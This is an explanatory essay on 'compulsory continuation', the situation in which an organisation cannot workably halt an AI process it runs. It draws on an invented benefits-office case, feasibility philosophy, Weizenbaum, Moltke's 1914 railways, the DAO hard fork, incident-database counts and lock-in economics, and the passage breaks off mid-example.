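# Compulsory continuation: when an organisation can no longer stop an AI process it runs

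## What compulsory continuation is

Compulsory continuation occurs when an organisation keeps running an automated process because it has no workable way to stop or refuse it. The organisation may know that the process does harm, and it may have an off switch and someone whose job includes pressing it. But it has no other way to get the work done, so stopping the process would also do harm, possibly more and sooner. An AI model that resists its own shutdown is a separate problem.

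An invented case shows how an organisation can lose the ability to stop an AI process. A regional office pays housing benefit to people on low incomes. For years caseworkers read each claim, worked out what the household should receive and signed the decision. Then the office buys a system that does this work from wage and rent records. The system is quicker and gets most claims right. The caseworkers retire or move to other departments, and the office does not replace them. In the fourth year an appeals officer notices that many of the people who complain are paid weekly. The system adds up the wages that arrive in each calendar month, so when a month has five paydays, it treats the fifth as a pay rise and cuts the benefit.

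The director wants caseworkers to decide cases by hand until the supplier fixes the fault, but learns that nobody can still do it, so the next payments go out with the error in them. Two former caseworkers still work in the building, but they have other jobs now. The paper form is gone, and the handbook describes rules that parliament has since changed twice.

### The pipeline, step by step

The office's decisions come out of a chain of five steps. Other people and other offices have come to rely on each of them.

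| Step | What happens | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data in | Wage reports from employers, rent figures from landlords and entries from the population register reach the claimant's record every night | The score, and a school-meals office that copies the household data |
| Score | A model estimates the household's monthly income and the chance that the claim contains an error | The decision, and a fraud team that visits the highest-scoring households |
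| Decision | A rule turns the estimate into an award, a cut or a refusal, and a letter goes out | The payment, and the right of appeal, since a claimant cannot contest a decision that does not exist |
| Payment | A file goes to the bank every second Thursday | Tenants, and the landlords who wait for the rent |
| Appeal | An officer reviews a contested decision and sends a faulty one back | Claimants with a wrong decision, who have no other remedy |

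The fault is in the score, where the model turns wage reports into a monthly income. The decision rule accepts only the model's estimate as input, so switching off the model alone stops decisions the same day and payments on the next Thursday. Payments stop for the weekly earners whom the system was underpaying, and also for the pensioners and salaried tenants whom it was paying correctly.

Cutting off the data does less harm at first, because the system keeps paying based on last month's records. But it also leaves wrong cuts in place and misses every household where someone has since lost a job or had a child. Stopping the payment file leaves tenants without money for rent while wrong decisions accumulate.

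In this office, even a successful appeal sends the case back through the same model. A person still reads the file on appeal, but the appeals officer can only set the decision aside and return the case.

The office has one crude remedy left, which is to repeat each household's last correct payment for a month or two. This would work if the payment software accepts a payment with no decision behind it and the law lets the office make one. Nobody checked either condition while there was still time to act on the result.

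### The terms, applied to the office

A *halt* interrupts a running process, either temporarily or for good. Switching the model off for a weekend and scrapping it are both halts. *Refusal* means declining to start a process, to feed it a case or to act on its output. The office could have refused by not buying the system. A clerk could refuse now by holding back the files of weekly earners, or a payments officer by not passing on a cut. Refusal can be much narrower than a halt, which makes it attractive here because the salaried tenants would still get their money. But somebody has to decide the cases that the clerk holds back, and the two former caseworkers might manage the worst of them.

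The office has a switch but no *option to halt*, meaning a halt that the organisation could carry out in time with the authority, mechanism and fallback it has now. If the office can train new caseworkers in nine months, it can have an option to halt in nine months, but it has none for next Thursday. An organisation can lose the option without anyone choosing to give it up. In the first year, when the caseworkers still worked there, this office could have gone back to deciding by hand within days. It lost that ability gradually as they retired, and probably nobody recorded the loss, because the system was running and the office never tried working without it.

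The *fallback* is the people, procedures or second system that can do the work once the process has stopped. Without one, the office cannot reach a *safe state*, in which the stopped process does no further harm and the work that depended on it gets done another way. The benefits office can end the wrongful cuts by switching the process off, but to reach a safe state it also needs another way to get rent money to tenants.

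*Stop authority* is the recognised power to order a halt and have the order obeyed. The appeals officer who found the fault has no such power. The director formally has it, but if the supplier runs the software on its own servers and a ministry controls the payment file, the director's order takes effect only when both act on it.

The *stopping cost* is everything lost by halting the process, including the work left undone while the organisation builds a fallback. An office that could stop, even with heavy losses, still has a choice, and somebody in it ought to make that choice openly. The boundary between a high stopping cost and having no option is blurred, because "workable" in the definition is a matter of judgement and the director could halt the process tonight.

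The *provider* develops or supplies an AI system, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. Here the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. If something goes wrong, the office has to answer to the tenants, but only the company can repair the model, and it owes the tenants nothing directly. A single organisation can be both provider and deployer, as when an AI company uses its own model to write its software.

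The system in the example is fairly simple. It takes in a record, produces an estimate and does nothing until the next record arrives. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little supervision. Suppose the office's next system is an agent that, over several days, writes to employers about odd wage figures, asks landlords for missing tenancy agreements, corrects the record and prepares the payment. Stopping the agent would leave some claims half processed, with the letter sent but the record not yet corrected, and someone would have to find out which ones.

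### Related terms

"Compulsory continuation" is not an established term, but researchers have studied parts of the problem under other names. Economists use *lock-in* for a state in which past adoption has made leaving a system costlier than staying, even if a better choice exists. Lock-in can be harmless, as when a firm is locked in to good accounting software. In computer science, *interruptibility* concerns whether an operator can intervene in a running system, especially one that learns, without spoiling how it behaves afterwards. Interruptibility is a property of the machine, and a fully interruptible model would not have helped the benefits director. Researchers who study *abandonment* look at organisations that did drop a system, and why.

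*Dependence* is the least precise of these terms, but the closest to compulsory continuation. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that grew out of a meeting with British Foreign Office staff, lists six properties that make a system hard to shut down, which it calls "un-unpluggability": rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Dependence makes a system hard to remove for two reasons: removal damages the things that rely on the system, which makes it less desirable, and the people harmed have a motive to oppose it. The essay therefore raises the question of who the "we" in its title is. In the benefits case, "we" would have to include landlords, who want the payments to continue, and the majority of tenants, for whom the system works.

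An organisation can depend on an AI process without being in compulsory continuation, as long as it can still stop the process. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) draw a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they discuss whether humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future. They argue that delegating decisions to AI does not establish such a loss, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Similarly, an office that leaves every decision to software but keeps a practised team of caseworkers depends on the software from day to day but can still stop using it.

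### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The idea predates current AI systems. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can interfere with a machine at any time because humans made it. He argued that machines act much faster than people within a limited range of tasks. People may be able to understand what a machine is doing, but perhaps only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless.

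Wiener also argued that the power to change a machine's course does not help an operator who cannot tell that the course needs changing. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he cannot feel the position of his own limbs. With a machine that handles its data faster than its owners can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. Six months is a long time, so the danger evidently depends on how fast the machine runs relative to how soon its owner learns what it is doing. Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" had better be sure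 that its purpose is the one they really want.

This explains the words "in time" in the option to halt, and how an error about paydays could run for years. It does not explain why the director has to carry on after learning the truth. The bottle maker, by contrast, can shut down the line on the day he learns the truth, though it may be too late to save the firm.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, quoted Wiener's article in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) and took the argument further. He argued that teams of programmers piece large government and military systems together over years, and that most of the programmers have left by the time the systems come into use. No person or small group then understands them. The organisation decides by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and it cannot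 safely alter them, because any substantial change is likely to break the whole system. His everyday example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which everyone disliked but nobody could remove because too many people depended on them. He thought that past a certain threshold people cannot abandon such systems, and that there is a great risk the systems will keep growing as they pass from one generation to the next. He did not say how to tell where the threshold lies.

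The best-known version comes from Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage reproduced in Carr's *Eliza's World* (2008). Weizenbaum wrote that a computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is so enmeshed in the vital parts that it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this is virtually a tautology, but thought it a useful reminder that introducing computers into a complex activity may be "an irreversible commitment".

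He added a historical claim, which is not a tautology. American society did not need the computer to survive after the war, but government and business adopted it eagerly, and it then became essential to the survival of society in the form the computer had helped to give it. Weizenbaum's *Computadores, Ferramentas, e Razão Humana* (1991), a Portuguese translation of a reprinted chapter, argues that the United States supplied its armies in the Second World War and built the atomic bomb without digital computers. It says the banks would not have collapsed without them either, though they could not have grown into their later form. Yet if every computer suddenly vanished, it argues, much of the industrial world would fall into confusion and possibly chaos. Both parts of the claim can be true together, as they are for the benefits office, which did not need the system when it bought it but cannot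 do without it four years later.

Weizenbaum used welfare administration as an example. He argued that people could have run it by their own judgement, in neighbourhoods and small regions. Instead, agencies used the computer to automate and centralise it. This gave some people an interest in maintaining the new system, which hindered change even after good reasons for it had accumulated. Refusing the computer would have been easy at the start. The blog commentary *computer power conserves power* (2021) quotes a long passage in which Weizenbaum recalled that managers often studied their operations closely before a computer arrived. In a great many cases they found ways to improve them without one, but they often installed the computer anyway, for reasons such as fashion or prestige. His account illustrates how a commitment can begin, but it is one observer's and gives no figures for how often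 this happens.

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, objected in a reply published with Carr's essay. He replaced "computer" with "printing" throughout the famous passage and found that it still read as true. Society cannot do without printing either, and in Kelly's view is better for having it, so a technology's being indispensable and irreversible is no reason by itself to worry. Kelly is right, which is why dependence and compulsory continuation need separate names. Nobody at the benefits office would have minded depending on the system if it had counted paydays correctly. But the comparison with printing fails when something goes wrong. A publisher who finds a dangerous misprint in a medical handbook can stop one press and leave the others running. The benefits office has a single pipeline, so shutting it down to stop the wrongful cuts would also stop the payments that everybody needs for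 rent.

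## Whether stopping is ever impossible

A benefits director who says "we cannot stop" may mean that no switch works, that nobody has the power to order a halt, that a halt would cost too much, or that nobody wants to give the order. Each problem needs a different remedy, and an unwilling organisation has an obvious reason to say it is unable. Asking what would have to change for the halt to happen helps to tell them apart.

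| What "we cannot stop" means | What would have to change | How it would look in the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism exists | Someone would have to build a way to stop the process. Until then it runs on, even if everybody agrees to a halt and accepts the losses | The software has no setting that suspends the cuts and lets the other payments through |
| No one has the authority | The person who wants the halt would have to gain the power to order it, or persuade whoever has that power | The supplier runs the model and takes orders only from the ministry |
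| The cost is unbearable | The losses would have to shrink, or someone else would have to take them on | The switch works and the director may use it, but tenants would miss their rent until the office trains new caseworkers |
| No one is willing | Somebody would have to decide differently | The director has the switch, the authority and the caseworkers, but does not want the fault in the newspapers |

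The table has no row for a missing fallback because the machine can still be stopped without one. The lack of a fallback makes stopping more harmful, and in the benefits office that harm falls mostly on tenants, who have no say in the decision. The word "unbearable" can therefore mislead, since the people who use it are often not the ones who would be harmed.

### Likely success if one tried

Philosophers discuss this as a question of feasibility. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood describes three main accounts of it, one of which treats an action as infeasible when nobody can achieve it without undue sacrifice or harm. He rejects that account mainly because people stop considering an option once they think it infeasible, whereas a very bad option should often stay under consideration because every alternative may be worse. A benefits office director who calls a halt "impossible" when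 it would be terrible has stopped comparing it with carrying on, which may be worse.

Feasibility cannot be defined as plain probability either. Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, as Southwood points out, but it could. He and Geoffrey Brennan therefore proposed in 2007 that an action is feasible for an agent when the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. On this view, the Australian government could resettle refugees on the mainland, no matter how opposed it is to trying, but it could not eradicate recreational drugs however hard it tried. By the same account, an organisation is unable to stop an AI process if it has no mechanism for doing so, but not if it is merely unwilling.

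Whether stopping is possible then depends largely on what the agent is trying to do. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, defines an action to include its result, so giving CPR and saving a life are different actions. Switching off the benefits model is likewise a different action from reaching a safe state, and the director could do the first tonight but not the second by next Thursday. "No workable way to stop" seems best understood as being unable to reach a safe state. The time limit matters too. Southwood notes that people judge it more feasible to close Australia's offshore asylum centres this year than this week.

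The account has trouble with agents who cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning in water full of harmless ones. Phelps would easily succeed if he tried, so the account implies that the rescue is feasible for him, but there is no chance that he will try. One defence is that people who call the rescue infeasible confuse what Phelps can do with what he can bring himself to do. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this defence fails because it either leaves the phobia case unsolved or exposes the account to new counterexamples.

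Stemplowska's repair is to ask whether any conceivable reward or threat would get the agent to act. If one would, the agent is merely unwilling. If none would, as with someone who has gone without sleep for days and cannot stay awake even for "the promise of a world", the agent is unable. She makes an exception for people who refuse because they think the act wrong. No bribe would make most people commit murder, but that does not make them incapable of it. She also borrows the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between difficulty and cost. Cycling a friend from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult but not costly, while kissing a frog is costly but not difficult, and only difficulty bears on feasibility. Stemplowska developed the view further in *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), arguing that David Estlund's version of the "if one tried" account counts too many actions as feasible.

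The incentive test can mislead when applied to an organisation, because the incentive may also give it the means to stop. Suppose a ministry offers the benefits office fifty million pounds to halt its model, and the office does. The director may simply have been unwilling before, or the office may have been unable to stop until the money paid for temporary caseworkers. A cleaner test would use an incentive that affects the decision-makers without adding to the office's resources, such as a court's threat to fine the director personally. If the director would then stop the model with the office's current staff and software, the obstacle was unwillingness.

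Organisations also raise the problem of many hands. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, derives a group's ability from the abilities of its members. She concludes that the German army could not have overthrown Hitler, even though it had weapons, training and access, because its soldiers could not do their parts. A soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informant and been killed. She admits that a soldier could have made a reckless attempt. Her account therefore makes ability depend partly on how bad the consequences of trying would be, which Stemplowska tries to avoid, although a plot revealed so early would also be unlikely to succeed.

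Stemplowska adds a condition about knowledge. If everyone on Earth tried to touch their nose next Tuesday, nearly everyone would manage it, but the joint action is not feasible because most people have no way of learning that anyone wants it. In another of her examples, two people in separate rooms each face 1,000 numbered buttons and can save a life only by pressing the same number. They cannot communicate, and though they might succeed by luck, she does not count a lucky guess as an ability. A halt that needs the director, the supplier and the ministry to act on the same day is easier because they can telephone each other, but they still have to know whom to call and what each must switch off.

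### Moltke and the railways

On 1 August 1914 Germany was mobilising for war on two fronts, with a plan that sent most of its armies west against France before turning on Russia. The trains ran to a timetable, and a single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars. According to a popular account by HistoryNet, a telegram from the German ambassador in London led Kaiser Wilhelm II to believe, wrongly, that Britain would guarantee French neutrality. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, to march the whole army east instead. Moltke replied that this was impossible, because the deployment of millions could not be improvised and the arrangements had taken a year to complete. If the Kaiser insisted, Moltke said, he would have "a disorganized mob of armed men" with no supplies.

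In his last point, Moltke conceded that the army could go east but warned of the state in which it would arrive. He was probably right that Germany could not put its whole army into the east, ready to fight, within days. But smaller changes were possible, such as holding back the western advance, which the Kaiser did that same evening. According to Historydraft, an online timeline, he kept his troops out of Luxembourg until a telegram from George V cleared up the misunderstanding, and then told Moltke he could do as he wanted.

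Hermann von Staab, who ran the General Staff's railway department, learned of the exchange only after the war. In 1925 he published a book to show that Moltke had been wrong. According to a passage on the blog Weapons and Warfare, he claimed that with notice on 1 August, four of the seven armies could have been in the east by 15 August, leaving three to defend the west. In HistoryNet's account, he needed only ten days. Staab was an expert on the railways, but he was outraged on behalf of his department and defending its reputation, and nobody ever ran his timetable. His plan was also only a partial redirection, while the Kaiser had asked about moving all seven armies. Moving four may have been possible even if moving all seven was not.

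HistoryNet adds that the staff had a carefully prepared plan for an eastern attack and practised rerouting trains every year. The yearly practice supports Staab more than the plan does, because the General Staff had stopped updating the plan in 1913 and it was more than a year out of date by August 1914.

The most damaging fact for Moltke is that he did not ask Staab. On the "if one tried" account, Moltke was predicting what would happen if the railway department tried, and Staab, one of his own officers, was best placed to make that prediction. Others in the army may have known how to turn it even though Moltke did not. Moltke was probably also reluctant, since he had spent years on the western plan. The politician Matthias Erzberger later said that Moltke had admitted to him, within six months, that the larger part of the army should have gone east first. None of this proves that the redirection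 would have worked, but it shows how a senior person can sincerely report that something is impossible when nobody has checked.

### The DAO theft

Moltke may have been wrong to think he had no mechanism for stopping. In 2016 the builders of a financial system intended it to have no such mechanism, but the people who ran it found one. The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a contract on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, and a contract on it is a program that those computers execute exactly as written. The DAO had no director who could suspend payments. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw that let a withdrawal call itself repeatedly, and drained about $50 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, according to the DAO Wiki's *How-To withdraw funds from the withdrawal contract*.

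Nobody could repair or halt the contract from within, so Ethereum's developers looked for a remedy in the blockchain it ran on. A milder remedy failed because of a security flaw, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. That left a "hard fork", in which the operators of the network's computers switch to a new version of the record. Detrio (2017) notes in *EIP-779*, the official record of the change, that the system's rules stayed the same. The new version moved the ether from a list of accounts into a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) announced in *Hard Fork Completed* on 20 July that the fork had moved about 12 million ether, and that roughly 85% of the miners, the operators who add new entries to the chain, were working on the forked version.

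A mechanism therefore existed, one layer below where everyone had looked for it, but the authority to use it was harder to establish. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that neither the foundation nor any other single entity could make the decision. The foundation used a community vote to set the default in its own software, and each operator could still choose otherwise. The foundation also had to act quickly, because the change would have become impractical after a certain point.

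Some users objected on principle that "code is law" and that any forced change, even one that reverses a crime, destroys what makes a blockchain worth having (Fortune, 2016). They were arguing that people should not stop the process, rather than that they cannot. They could also act on this view, because software for the old chain remained available. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016), the foundation put its resources behind the forked chain but accepted that others might run the old software separately. The theft still stands on the old chain, so the halt worked only for the people who moved to the new version, which in this case was most of them.

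The DAO was a simple program with no AI in it, and most organisations have no large group of operators willing to rewrite the record for them. But the case is a good reason to distrust claims that a process is unstoppable by design, because these usually describe the controls on only one layer of a system, and somebody normally runs the layer underneath.

### Perez's incident data

Two famous cases are too few to show how often stopping is impossible. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), gives the best available count. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which in its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a coding scheme and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models read the database's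 summary and up to eight news reports, then recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez decided in advance how disagreements would be settled and judged some of the hard cases himself.

Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was under way. He did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete, so a 2016 incident in which a security robot knocked down a small child in a shopping mall counts as "no stop", although the mall docked its robots within days.

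In the 241 incidents where something stopped the system, it was usually an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people picture as a "kill switch", stopped only 32.

Perez classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop in principle. Of the 972 in which the system was not stopped, 340 had a means of stopping it that nobody used. In the other 632, a means of stopping it was possible but did not exist. Perez attributed 506 of these gaps to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to technology that had not been built. His typical case of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts kept using it for years after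 its errors and racial skew became public, and no institution had the job of suspending it.

The balance reverses for physical harms and for agentic systems, which for Perez include self-driving cars and robots as well as software agents.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
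| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 |

The 30 technical gaps among agentic systems involve 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. These cases provide little evidence about the kind of agent that might prepare payments in a benefits office, and the data end before the incidents with OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Agentic systems were the most likely to be stopped, in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic tools. Perez does not know whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous.

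The study's count of zero does not show how common compulsory continuation is. A stop counts as "feasible in principle" even if someone would first have had to invent a sensor or pass a law, and an operator who had neither at the time could not have stopped. The scale also does not record the consequences of stopping. An office that could switch off its model but would leave its tenants unpaid would probably be coded as having an available stop that it did not use, the same as a company that did not care.

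"Authority" is also a broad category. If a company could shut down its own system but no law obliges it to, one coder may say that a stop was available but unused, while another may say that there was no stop because nobody could compel one. The two models disagreed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 cases. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez called the stop available, which works against his own thesis. The category remains ambiguous even in cases where the models agreed, because the same incident can be a lack of authority from a victim's or regulator's position and a lack of willingness from the company's.

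Deepfakes raise a larger doubt. Perez classifies harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap because, in Perez's view, victims mainly lack a duty on someone to take the content down and a remedy that works across borders. Both models cited this rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506 authority cases. Without those 249, authority gaps would still outnumber technical ones by 257 to 126. But Perez also notes that nobody can reliably screen such content before it appears. A reader who gave that fact more weight might count the 249 as technical, and technical gaps would then outnumber authority gaps by 375 to 257. The main finding, that authority is usually missing, therefore depends heavily on one classification. The reversal for physical harms and agentic systems does not depend on it in the same way, although Perez did not plan that breakdown in advance and treats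 it as exploratory.

Like other such catalogues, the database contains only what people reported. Operators who quietly stop a system before it does harm rarely make the news, so the true share of stopped systems is probably higher than 20%. The models' assessments of feasibility matched in only 60% of incidents before Perez resolved the differences. When he checked 24 cases where the assessments had matched, chosen for their difficulty, he changed five. It still seems likely that stopping is rarely outright impossible and that people often don't stop a system when they could, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

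### "We could not stop, so we are not to blame"

An organisation that has done harm will often fall back on inability as an excuse. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The organisation could not stop the process.
2. Nobody ought to do what they cannot do.
3. So it is not true that the organisation ought to have stopped the process.
4. An agent deserves blame only for failing to do what it ought to have done.
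5. So the organisation does not deserve blame for the harm.

An organisation that says it could not stop an AI process often could have. It may have been unwilling, or it may have judged that stopping would do too much damage. In the second case it may have been right to continue, but it should defend that decision by comparing the harm of continuing with the harm of halting. Claiming that it was unable to stop lets it avoid making that comparison in public. A person who lacked the authority to stop the process is excused, but perhaps not the people who had that authority or who arranged matters so that nobody did.

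If the organisation really could not stop the process, the principle that "ought" implies "can" would mean that it had no obligation to stop it. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) lists Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among the principle's supporters, along with a few philosophers who reject it. In an experiment in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, most participants said that a man ought to keep a promise he could no longer keep, but only when the inability was his own fault. Defenders of the principle can answer that people use "ought" loosely, and that the participants meant only that he had behaved badly. A survey cannot settle which use of the word is right.

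The excuse can be answered even if the principle is true. Even if the benefits office could not have stopped on the Thursday in question without leaving tenants unpaid, and so had no duty to stop then, it could have kept a practised team of caseworkers in the first year, when that would have been cheap. If it ought to have done so, it failed to do something it was able to do, and the later harm followed from that failure.

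International law has a similar rule in Article 23 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which lets a state plead *force majeure* when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The plea fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, "either alone or in combination with other factors", or if the state had assumed the risk. The article binds states, not companies or benefits offices, so it serves here only as a model. Its standard is demanding, because few organisations could say that the loss of their staff had nothing to do with their conduct.

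The reply overlooks that an organisation deserves much less blame for disabling itself if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. The benefits office could argue that the caseworkers left one at a time and no single departure mattered. That argument would have been stronger before Weizenbaum described how computers become impossible to remove, and it gets weaker each time the same thing happens to another organisation.

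It may also be hard to find a guilty person. Lawford-Smith argues that a group can deserve blame when none of its members does. In her example, four furniture removers drop a piano on a child, and lifting the piano takes all four. If each reasonably believes that the others will run away, none of them is obliged to try to lift it alone, yet the company could have lifted it and should have. Stemplowska disagrees, using a case of Estlund's in which a patient needs both a surgeon and a colleague who does the stitching. Each goes golfing, with good reason to think the other will not turn up, and the patient dies. She argues that if the two had no means of coordinating, saving the patient was not feasible and neither of them left the patient to die.

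Her argument works only if they cannot communicate. But managers in one office hold meetings, and any of them could have asked in the second year who would decide the claims if the system failed. The office therefore has little excuse on either view. Lawford-Smith would blame the office itself, and Stemplowska could fault the managers who could have asked but did not.

Even if the office is to blame for losing its caseworkers, the director still faces the same bad choice on the Thursday when the payments are due. But if the office can train new staff in nine months, it can use the excuse of having no caseworkers for nine months at most, and only if it starts training them now.

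## How adoption raises the cost of stopping

The benefits office became unable to stop the AI process as its caseworkers left, even though the software hardly changed. Economists have studied how using a technology makes it harder to give up, but mostly in whole markets rather than single offices.

### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns when each new adopter makes it more attractive to the next. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) imagines an island where cars are introduced all at once and drivers do not care which side of the road they use. The first choices are haphazard, but each side gets safer as more people drive on it, so once one side is far enough ahead, everybody joins it. The winning side need not be the better one, and small payments to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch.

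In Arthur's model, buyers arrive in random order to replace a worn-out machine with technology A or technology B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. For a buyer who prefers B, A is worth a + s·n(A) and B is worth b + s·n(B), where b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the value each earlier adopter adds. This buyer chooses A once A's lead, n(A) − n(B), exceeds (b − a)/s. If the preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 1, that happens when A is more than 10 adopters ahead. From then on, everyone chooses A. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that lock-in can get worse when buyers form rational expectations about what later buyers will choose.

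Arthur's model explains why an organisation looking for an alternative may find nobody offering one. It does not cover buyers who want to leave, because its buyers keep the machine they have chosen. It therefore does not fully explain the benefits office, where using the new method also makes the old one harder to resume. An office that automates stops hiring caseworkers. When many offices do so, fewer people learn the job, and an office that wants to go back has fewer caseworkers to hire.

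### The case that staying is efficient

Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior technology. They discuss a table of Arthur's in which technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and B gives only 4, but after a hundred adoptions A gives 20 and B gives 34. Each newcomer picks A, and everyone ends up with less than they could have had. They reply that this happens only if nobody acts on the difference. The owner of B could sell cheaply to early adopters and earn the money back later, and buyers who expect a large market would choose B from the start.

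They also dispute the standard examples. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised a US Navy study that favoured his own keyboard over the usual QWERTY layout. The Betamax video format had a two-year start on VHS and still lost, because buyers wanted tapes long enough for a film or a football game.

More importantly, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that a choice can be regrettable and costly to undo, yet still have been reasonable given what people knew when they made it. They call lock-in inefficient only if some feasible alternative would have done better after counting all the costs of change. By that standard, a director who keeps a faulty system running because there are too few caseworkers to replace it may be acting efficiently. But the same standard applies to the earlier decision to let the caseworkers go, which was inefficient if keeping them would have been worth their wages.

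Liebowitz and Margolis are also less confident outside markets, where nobody profits from selling a better solution. Tenants cannot take their claims to a rival benefits office, and the weekly earners who lose from the fault cannot realistically pay the office to stop.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what ties a customer to one supplier's AI model, including access credentials, links to other software, and prompts and tests tuned to that model's behaviour. Even so, the startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will do much of the work of switching. The lasting barriers would then be data that a customer cannot export and business partners who refuse to move.

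But an organisation can change suppliers and still be unable to stop using AI. Lindy was no better able to do without AI after the move, and the benefits office would still have no caseworkers if it replaced its model. Building the software in-house does not remove the dependence either. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, points out that a firm that builds with AI agents owns its code but relies on somebody else's AI infrastructure. Being able to leave a supplier still helps when something goes wrong. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how switching costs weaken a customer's position after its monitoring finds a fault, since a supplier has less reason to fix a product if the customer cannot leave.

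### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that early on, people can still change a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, change was difficult.

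Adoption raises the cost of stopping because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and cheaply, does little damage, and takes little time or money to put right. He also favoured keeping several technical options in use, and many small units over a few large ones. A benefits office could follow this advice by automating one district at a time.

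Some faults are easy to find early. Months with five paydays come several times a year, so the benefits office could have found its fault in the first year by checking a few awards by hand, while it still had the staff to do it. The dilemma is more serious for harms that appear only at scale or after a long delay, as they did with the car.

Croy objects that ease of correction costs money. How much to spend on it depends on how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be, which Collingridge says nobody can predict. Someone who was completely ignorant of both would have no reason to pay for flexibility at all. Croy himself thinks that prediction improves by degrees, and that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct. He is right that an office cannot decide how many caseworkers to keep without some guess at the chance of a fault, though a rough guess may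 be enough.

### Sunk costs and stopping costs

Suppose the office paid 20 million euros for its system. That money is gone whether or not the office halts, so it is a sunk cost and should not affect the decision. The harm that tenants have already suffered is sunk in the same sense, although the office may owe them compensation. A stopping cost is one that the office would avoid by carrying on, such as a fee for suspending the supplier's contract.

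People confuse sunk costs with the cost of stopping because one past decision can produce both. When an office lays off its caseworkers and has an AI process decide claims, the severance pay is sunk, but the lack of caseworkers still matters because it determines how many claims would go undecided next month if the process stopped. A director who says "we have spent too much to stop now" is making the error behind much escalation of commitment, but one who says "we have nobody to decide the claims" may be reasoning correctly.

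### When halting pays

The cost of stopping depends on how many staff remain, as an invented example shows. A benefits office decides 10,000 cases a month by machine. It also employs *f* clerks, each of whom can decide 100 cases a month by hand, so it would need 100 clerks to decide every case without the machine. After a halt, the office takes six months to rebuild the full staff, and until then each undecided case costs 200 euros. The system has a fault that does 1 million euros of harm a month and takes eight months to repair.

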